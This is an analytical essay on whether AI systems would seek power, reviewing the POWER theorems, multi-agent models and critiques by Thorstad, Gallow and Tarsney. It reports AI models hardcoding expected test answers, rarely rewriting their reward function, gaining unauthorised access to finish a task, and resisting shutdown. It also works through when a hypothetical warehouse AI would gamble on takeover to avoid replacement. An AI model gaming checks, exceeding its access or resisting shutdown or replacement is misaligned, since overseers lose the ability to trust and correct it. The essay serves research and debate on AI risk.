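The first tests of power-seeking in language models mostly consisted of questions about their preferences. In 2022, Anthropic researchers used language models to write large sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as wealth, survival and changes to one's goals, then gave the questions to other models. Many of the answers indicated a willingness to acquire resources and preserve options. Hadshar's main reservation is that the models may have been reproducing what people write. Human text has many characters who want money and don't want to die, so a model could give these answers without ever acting on them.

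Imitation doesn't fully explain the results, because models with more training on human feedback expressed these desires more strongly. The people giving feedback may have preferred answers that sounded confident or human, in which case training reinforced the answers themselves. That would be a failure of training, but the system would not be choosing power as a means to something else.

In her interview with Hadshar, Krakovna discussed how language models often agree with whatever the user believes, which one could see as a way of gaining influence over people. She thought this was more likely a heuristic that training had reinforced than an intentional attempt to gain power.

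Tests of what a system does avoid some of these problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could independently copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It found them ineffective at all three. The tests helped show what GPT-4 could do, but a system that fails at such tasks may lack the ability, the motive or both.

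The episode with OpenAI's o1, which Ngo and colleagues cite, comes closer to the mechanism in the theorems, because the model gained unauthorised access to finish its task. But this was one task, and a system that had learned to complete tasks by any available route would have done the same without valuing options or access in general. Ngo and colleagues also mention text-based games, but developers had fine-tuned the models on the game's reward, so training could have reinforced the power-seeking moves directly.

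### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Language models also game specifications. When asked to write a program that passes certain tests, they sometimes write the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, often did this. People call this "reward hacking", and some have taken it as proof that language models pursue reward.

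Turner thinks the term conflates two behaviors. One is satisfying a task in an unintended way, as when a system writes the expected answers into its code. The other is pursuing reward for its own sake. A system that did this would prefer a higher reward signal to a completed task, and might try to alter the signal itself. He says almost all the cases developers have observed are of the first kind.

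As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model in stages from minor specification gaming to rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports his view that such systems don't naturally tamper with their reward. Turner accepts that the result doesn't rule out a system that pursues reward without tampering. The result also has little bearing on whether the model has some other long-term goal.

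The distinction matters for premise 4 because a system that pursued reward would fit the theorems rather well. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes its future reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and then keep its reward at the maximum forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. He doesn't think AIXI is a guide to real systems, because it maximizes reward by definition and doesn't resemble anything that reinforcement learning is known to produce.

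It is hard to tell from a model's reasoning whether it has the goals the theorems assume. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from text about AI. It may also want reward as a means to some other goal, or for its own sake. The theorems are about means to other goals, but all four possibilities can lead to the same sentence and the same action.

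### Telling the explanations apart

Turner has proposed a test for reward-seeking that deals with some of this ambiguity. Across a range of tasks, a system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could have only one. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal, and do both without having been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. To rule out imitation, he suggests repeating the result with a model whose training text contained nothing about AI.

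A similar test could examine the mechanism in the theorems. Researchers would put one system in the same situation many times, give it a different goal each time, and count how often it gained access or avoided shutdown. Access should not help with some of the goals. If the system gains access only when access is useful, it is probably choosing access as a means. A habit or an imitated pattern is a better explanation if the system gains access whatever its goal.

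The warehouse system might ignore an order to shut down for any of at least four reasons, and each suggests a change that should make the behaviour rarer.

| Why the system ignored the order | What should make this rarer |
|---|---|
| It was planning for a goal that shutdown would set back | Arranging for another system to finish the same work |
| Training rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it carried on out of habit | Giving the order when no task is under way |
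| It was imitating stories about AI systems that refuse to be switched off | Training it on text without such stories |
| It couldn't tell whether the order or the task came first | Stating plainly that the order comes first |

Clearer instructions are the easiest of these changes to try, but their effect is hard to interpret. If the system accepts shutdown after receiving them, it may have been confused before, or the instructions may have overridden a habit. A system with a long-term goal might also comply if it cared about following instructions. Operators of a real warehouse would have a problem in all four cases, but only the first involves the kind of agent that the theorems describe.

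Flawed reward functions are another way training could make resources an end in themselves, as Ngo and colleagues expect it might. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A manager might reward the warehouse system for keeping the shelves full because full shelves usually help with deliveries. The system could then learn to value full shelves for their own sake. If it did, it would keep buying stock even in a week with no deliveries, when a system that wanted stock only for deliveries would have no reason to. This would be a more direct route to resource-seeking than the one in the theorems.

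## From keeping options open to taking power from people

The fifth premise is that AI systems would keep their options open by taking power from people. Turner and colleagues don't prove this. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that they "do not yet formally understand" if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

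The theorems can hardly settle the question, because each model contains only one agent. People appear only in the rules for which state follows each action. If the agent locks its operators out of a building, the state changes, but the model has no measure of what the operators have lost.

In the model with a thousand final states, suppose the agent can avoid *off* either by persuading its operators to leave it running or by locking them out, and that each method leads to different final states. If persuasion leads to 900 of them and a lockout to 99, persuasion is best in 90% of orderings and a lockout in 9.9%. Swapping the numbers of final states swaps the percentages. Avoiding shutdown is best in 99.9% of orderings either way, so we can't infer anything from that figure about how often the agent would turn against its operators.

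Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built agents to lower or raise a human player's empowerment, a measure of how much the player's actions can influence what happens next. Agents that minimized it behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximized it were helpful. This suggests that losing power is bad for people. But the researchers chose those aims, so the experiments don't show that an agent with an unrelated aim would disempower anyone.

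### Three claims of rising strength

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

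Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't abandon them for a large gain. An agent with several goals can therefore find power useful and still not pursue it.

The example also shows why the degree of power-seeking matters. Most people pursue some money, for instance by working for a salary. Far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks so few people try partly because most find world domination unappealing, so better odds of success would not change their minds.

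Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a related point about the phrase "will be incentivised", which can mean either that an agent would benefit from having power or that pursuing power would be rational given the drawbacks and the risk of failure. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about what the agent wants.

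Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. Their results most naturally support the claim that an AI system whose goals would disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That would answer the objection that we could simply turn such a system off. But the objection only needs an answer if we already have reason to expect AI systems to pursue such goals, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

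Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap between keeping options open and taking power from people. The first is to argue that an agent would gather as many resources as possible, both to gain options and to stop people from removing them. Thorstad replies, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to argue that seeking POWER is dangerous in itself. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

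The charge is mostly fair, but Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim is narrower than the theorems because it covers only agents whose goals would already disempower humanity. The theorems cover agents with any rewards, so where their conditions hold, even an agent with a harmless goal will often have a reason to avoid shutdown. Operators who can't switch off a system have lost some power over it, whatever its goal, though this is far from the disempowerment of humanity.

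### Scruples and useful plans

A defender can reply with Carlsmith's point that a strategic planner with flawed objectives would have to keep overlooking useful plans to avoid seeking power. Thorstad considers robbing the bank but decides against it because the harm matters more to him than the money. An AI system can reject a plan in the same way only if its objectives give enough weight to the people the plan would harm.

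Suppose that taking power would be worth *G* to the system's other goals, and that the system gives a weight of *H* to the harm done to people. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and failure costs *C*, the attempt is worthwhile when

*p*(*G* − *H*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

For Thorstad and the bank, *H* is larger than *G*, so the robbery isn't worthwhile at any *p*. In Carlsmith's example of a billion-dollar cheque lying across the street, *H* is zero because nobody gets hurt. The disagreement is about how *H* would compare with *G* in trained systems.

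Thorstad describes two ways it could turn out badly. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it gives disempowerment some weight, but its other goals can easily outweigh it. For example, suppose the warehouse system treats the harm from a takeover as equal to losing a million deliveries, and a takeover would let it make 10,000 extra deliveries a day, starting tomorrow. With a daily discount rate of 0.99, the extra deliveries are worth as much as 990,000 made today, slightly less than the harm. With a rate of 0.999, they are worth almost ten million, far more than the harm.

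Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but even a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. He sees no example of misalignment nearly as severe as the argument requires. The known failures often involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects systems with a broad understanding of the world to make such mistakes less often.

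As an illustration, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he took from Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can recognise limits their instructions don't state. But the question has an obvious right answer, and a reply in conversation doesn't show how much weight a system gives to people when it acts. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to tell us.

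Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare such systems to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to people elsewhere. The comparison is more reassuring about extinction than about disempowerment, since states have often taken land and influence from weaker neighbours.

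The defender can also reply that Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a wide range of agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree, because it concerns the combined effect of many systems. A thousand systems could each take control of something much smaller than the world. But Carlsmith then has to explain why these losses of human control would add up instead of prompting people to reverse them.

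### POWER in games

To study how agents affect one another's power, one needs a model with several of them. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to games, with Turner as his mentor. Each player has a goal drawn from a known distribution and a strategy for pursuing it. A player's POWER is the most reward the player could expect if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals:

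POWERᵢ = E[max*ₐ* uᵢ(*a*, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here *a* is an action available to player *i*, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and uᵢ is player *i*'s expected reward.

The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed total, so one player can gain only if others lose. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that total, because no player's POWER can be lower than their expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to the total. The sum of the players' POWER equals the total only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

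Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the total is always 0.

| Ann's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, both players always play rock, so either could win every round by switching to paper. When Ann starts to choose at random, her POWER doesn't change, because Ben still plays rock. But Ben's POWER falls, because he can no longer exploit her. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as players get better, which fits Turner's earlier intuition that agents start to fight over resources only once they are advanced enough.

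One reader found the result rather obvious. Turner replied that he had at first expected total POWER in such games to be constant, and was surprised that it wasn't. The main limitation for premise 5 is that a constant-sum game assumes the players' interests are completely opposed. The theorem describes what happens to POWER in such a conflict, but it can't show that AI systems and people would be in one. Stavrianos and Turner planned to study the cases between opposed and identical goals.

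In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney gives an example in which one person can have power without anyone else losing it. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they would agree to any other toppings that one of them suggested. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order. Tarsney thinks that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. He leaves the exact conditions to future work.

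### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents whose goals were unrelated instead of opposed. They did this work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. In their simulations, one agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI, and both move around a grid. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies and train the AI to do as well as possible against them, again for many reward functions. Finally, they calculate both agents' POWER for every combination of positions.

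They then measure how the two sets of POWER values correlate. A correlation of 1 means that positions that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, and a negative correlation means that positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. In their first experiments, on a nine-cell grid, the correlation was 1 for agents with identical reward functions but about −0.5 for agents with independent ones. It rose to zero only when the researchers gave the agents the same reward function about 20% of the time.

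They repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells. In some runs the two agents could share a cell, but in others they couldn't, so one could block the other's way.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost options when they were side by side and so had reason to keep apart. But blocking made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER was especially low in those positions. This pattern appeared fairly suddenly as the researchers raised the discount rate above about 0.9.

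Harris and simonsdsuo call the general result "instrumental misalignment-by-default", but in the runs without blocking, it depends on how they chose the rewards. They drew a separate random reward for every *pair* of positions, so each agent's reward depended on where the other was, and each time the AI moved, the human faced a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other in those runs, and the correlation would have been exactly zero.

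The blocked corridor is better evidence for premise 5 because the AI can physically restrict the human there. But the experiment measures how valuable positions are on average, not how often the AI traps the human. The human's losses can also be small even when the correlation is negative. In one comparison without blocking, the human's POWER was about 4% lower (0.653 instead of 0.680) when the AI was at a junction rather than in a corridor.

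The human in these simulations can never adapt to the AI. The researchers justify this by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that we would seem to stand still. That gives the AI the kind of overwhelming advantage that the case for risk without an intelligence explosion is meant to avoid assuming. Harris agreed with a reader who suggested that the assumption might fail in the short term.

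Another reader asked about two agents who want the same house built but can't be sure of each other's intentions. Each might gather resources in case the other fails, and they could end up fighting even though their goals match. Harris said the model was of little use for this case, because its AI has full information about the human's policy. He and his co-author describe their findings as examples of what can happen, and say they have not systematically studied how common such cases are.

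### Random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that we should treat them as a random sample of all possible desires. He then asks which choices this would make more likely, without using Markov decision processes or POWER. He assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. The values are drawn independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average.

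In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, neither is favoured, so an agent that must either accept shutdown or seize control would be equally likely to do each. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the figure assumes we know nothing about what the agent wants, so it isn't a forecast for a system that people have trained.

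Gallow does find some biases, and one is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many different worlds has an expected value that averages many independent numbers, so it is usually middling and rarely the best available. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the standard deviation of an action's expected value is

*s* · √(P₁² + P₂² + P₃² + …)

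where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. The table gives the figures for an agent that has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Standard deviation | Chance that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to one outcome for certain | *s* | 39% |
| Flips a fair coin between two outcomes | 0.71*s* | 34% |
| Leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes | 0.32*s* | 27% |

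This is a weak bias, and it doesn't clearly favour taking power. With three actions to choose from, the agent has between a 25% and a 50% chance of choosing each one. Gallow suggests that a highly novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by protecting its own life than by ending it. Improving its own mind could also make its future less predictable, since it wouldn't know what it would choose afterwards.

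Another bias favours actions that allow more choices later, and it explains how Gallow's results fit with Turner's. In the waiting example, any two of the three final states are equally likely to be the better one, but waiting is still the best choice for a farsighted agent two thirds of the time, because it leads to two of the three. One critic of Gallow's results for single choices argued similarly that even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, most of the best plans could begin by improving technology.

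The two biases can conflict. Suppose one action leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another leads to a choice among three gambles. If the gambles were certain outcomes too, the agent would choose the action with three options 60% of the time. As each gamble spreads over more outcomes, that share falls towards 25%, because the gambles all become close to average, while at least one of two certain outcomes is better than average three times out of four. Gallow, replying to a comment on a draft, said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in such a conflict.

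Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that did try to preserve them might resist operators who wanted to retrain it, but it wouldn't necessarily want anything else from them. Gallow finds no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

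Gallow's negative results depend heavily on the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. A critic pointed out that real agents would probably value similar worlds similarly. An agent that wants paperclips will like nearly all worlds with more paperclips, and extra metal and energy can help it reach many of them. But if each world has its own unrelated value, having more of anything brings no general benefit. His model therefore excludes much of what makes resources useful in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples. Including it would require assumptions about what agents want, which Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to avoid.

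### When power can be ranked

Tarsney also gives his agents random goals, but he makes weaker assumptions about how the goals are chosen. He assumes only that permuted goals are equally likely, that no range of goals has zero chance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The table gives his simplest definition of power, followed by three variations. A lottery here is any set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

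| What the more powerful position offers | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and at least one more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with room to shift the odds in any direction | Is more likely to choose it |

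Tarsney thinks this supports some of the older claims. An agent that survives could usually choose to do nothing, which would have roughly the same effects as dying, so survival offers at least the lotteries that death does. Money, energy or computing power might let it improve the odds of whatever it wants. If so, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get these resources, though some agents might accept only a tiny risk.

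Most real choices don't fit any row of the table, because each action closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no cleverer definition can remove this problem completely. Suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one of *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*, and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. Another position lets it raise the probability of any one of them to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the remaining one *x*, the two positions are worth

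(1 + *x*)/2 and (3 + *x*)/5

Ruling out the worst outcome is better if *x* is above 1/3, and making the best one more likely is better if *x* is below 1/3. An agent that likes most outcomes wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only a few wants a better chance of getting one of them. We need to know something about agents' goals to say which position most of them would choose.

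The difficulty largely disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing is better than absolute power for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents that have a good chance of getting such power. He expects it to be much less predictive for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power. Pursuing power in such a world is usually risky, and it can require an agent to give up things it would like to have, such as a quiet private life.

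This bears on the case without an intelligence explosion. Suppose an agent's prospects without seeking power are worth *v*, where 0 is its worst outcome and 1 is its best. If a failed bid for absolute power would bring the worst outcome, the bid is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above *v*. A system far ahead of its rivals might have a 95% chance, which would make the bid worthwhile for any agent with a *v* below 0.95. A system with capable rivals might have a 10% chance, and would try only if its prospects were already very poor.

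An order to shut down can create that situation. The warehouse system might have a *v* of 0.8 while running normally and 0.05 once it learns its operators plan to replace it with a system that has different goals. A 10% chance of success would then be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If the replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, *v* would stay near 0.8, and the system would have no reason to take the risk.
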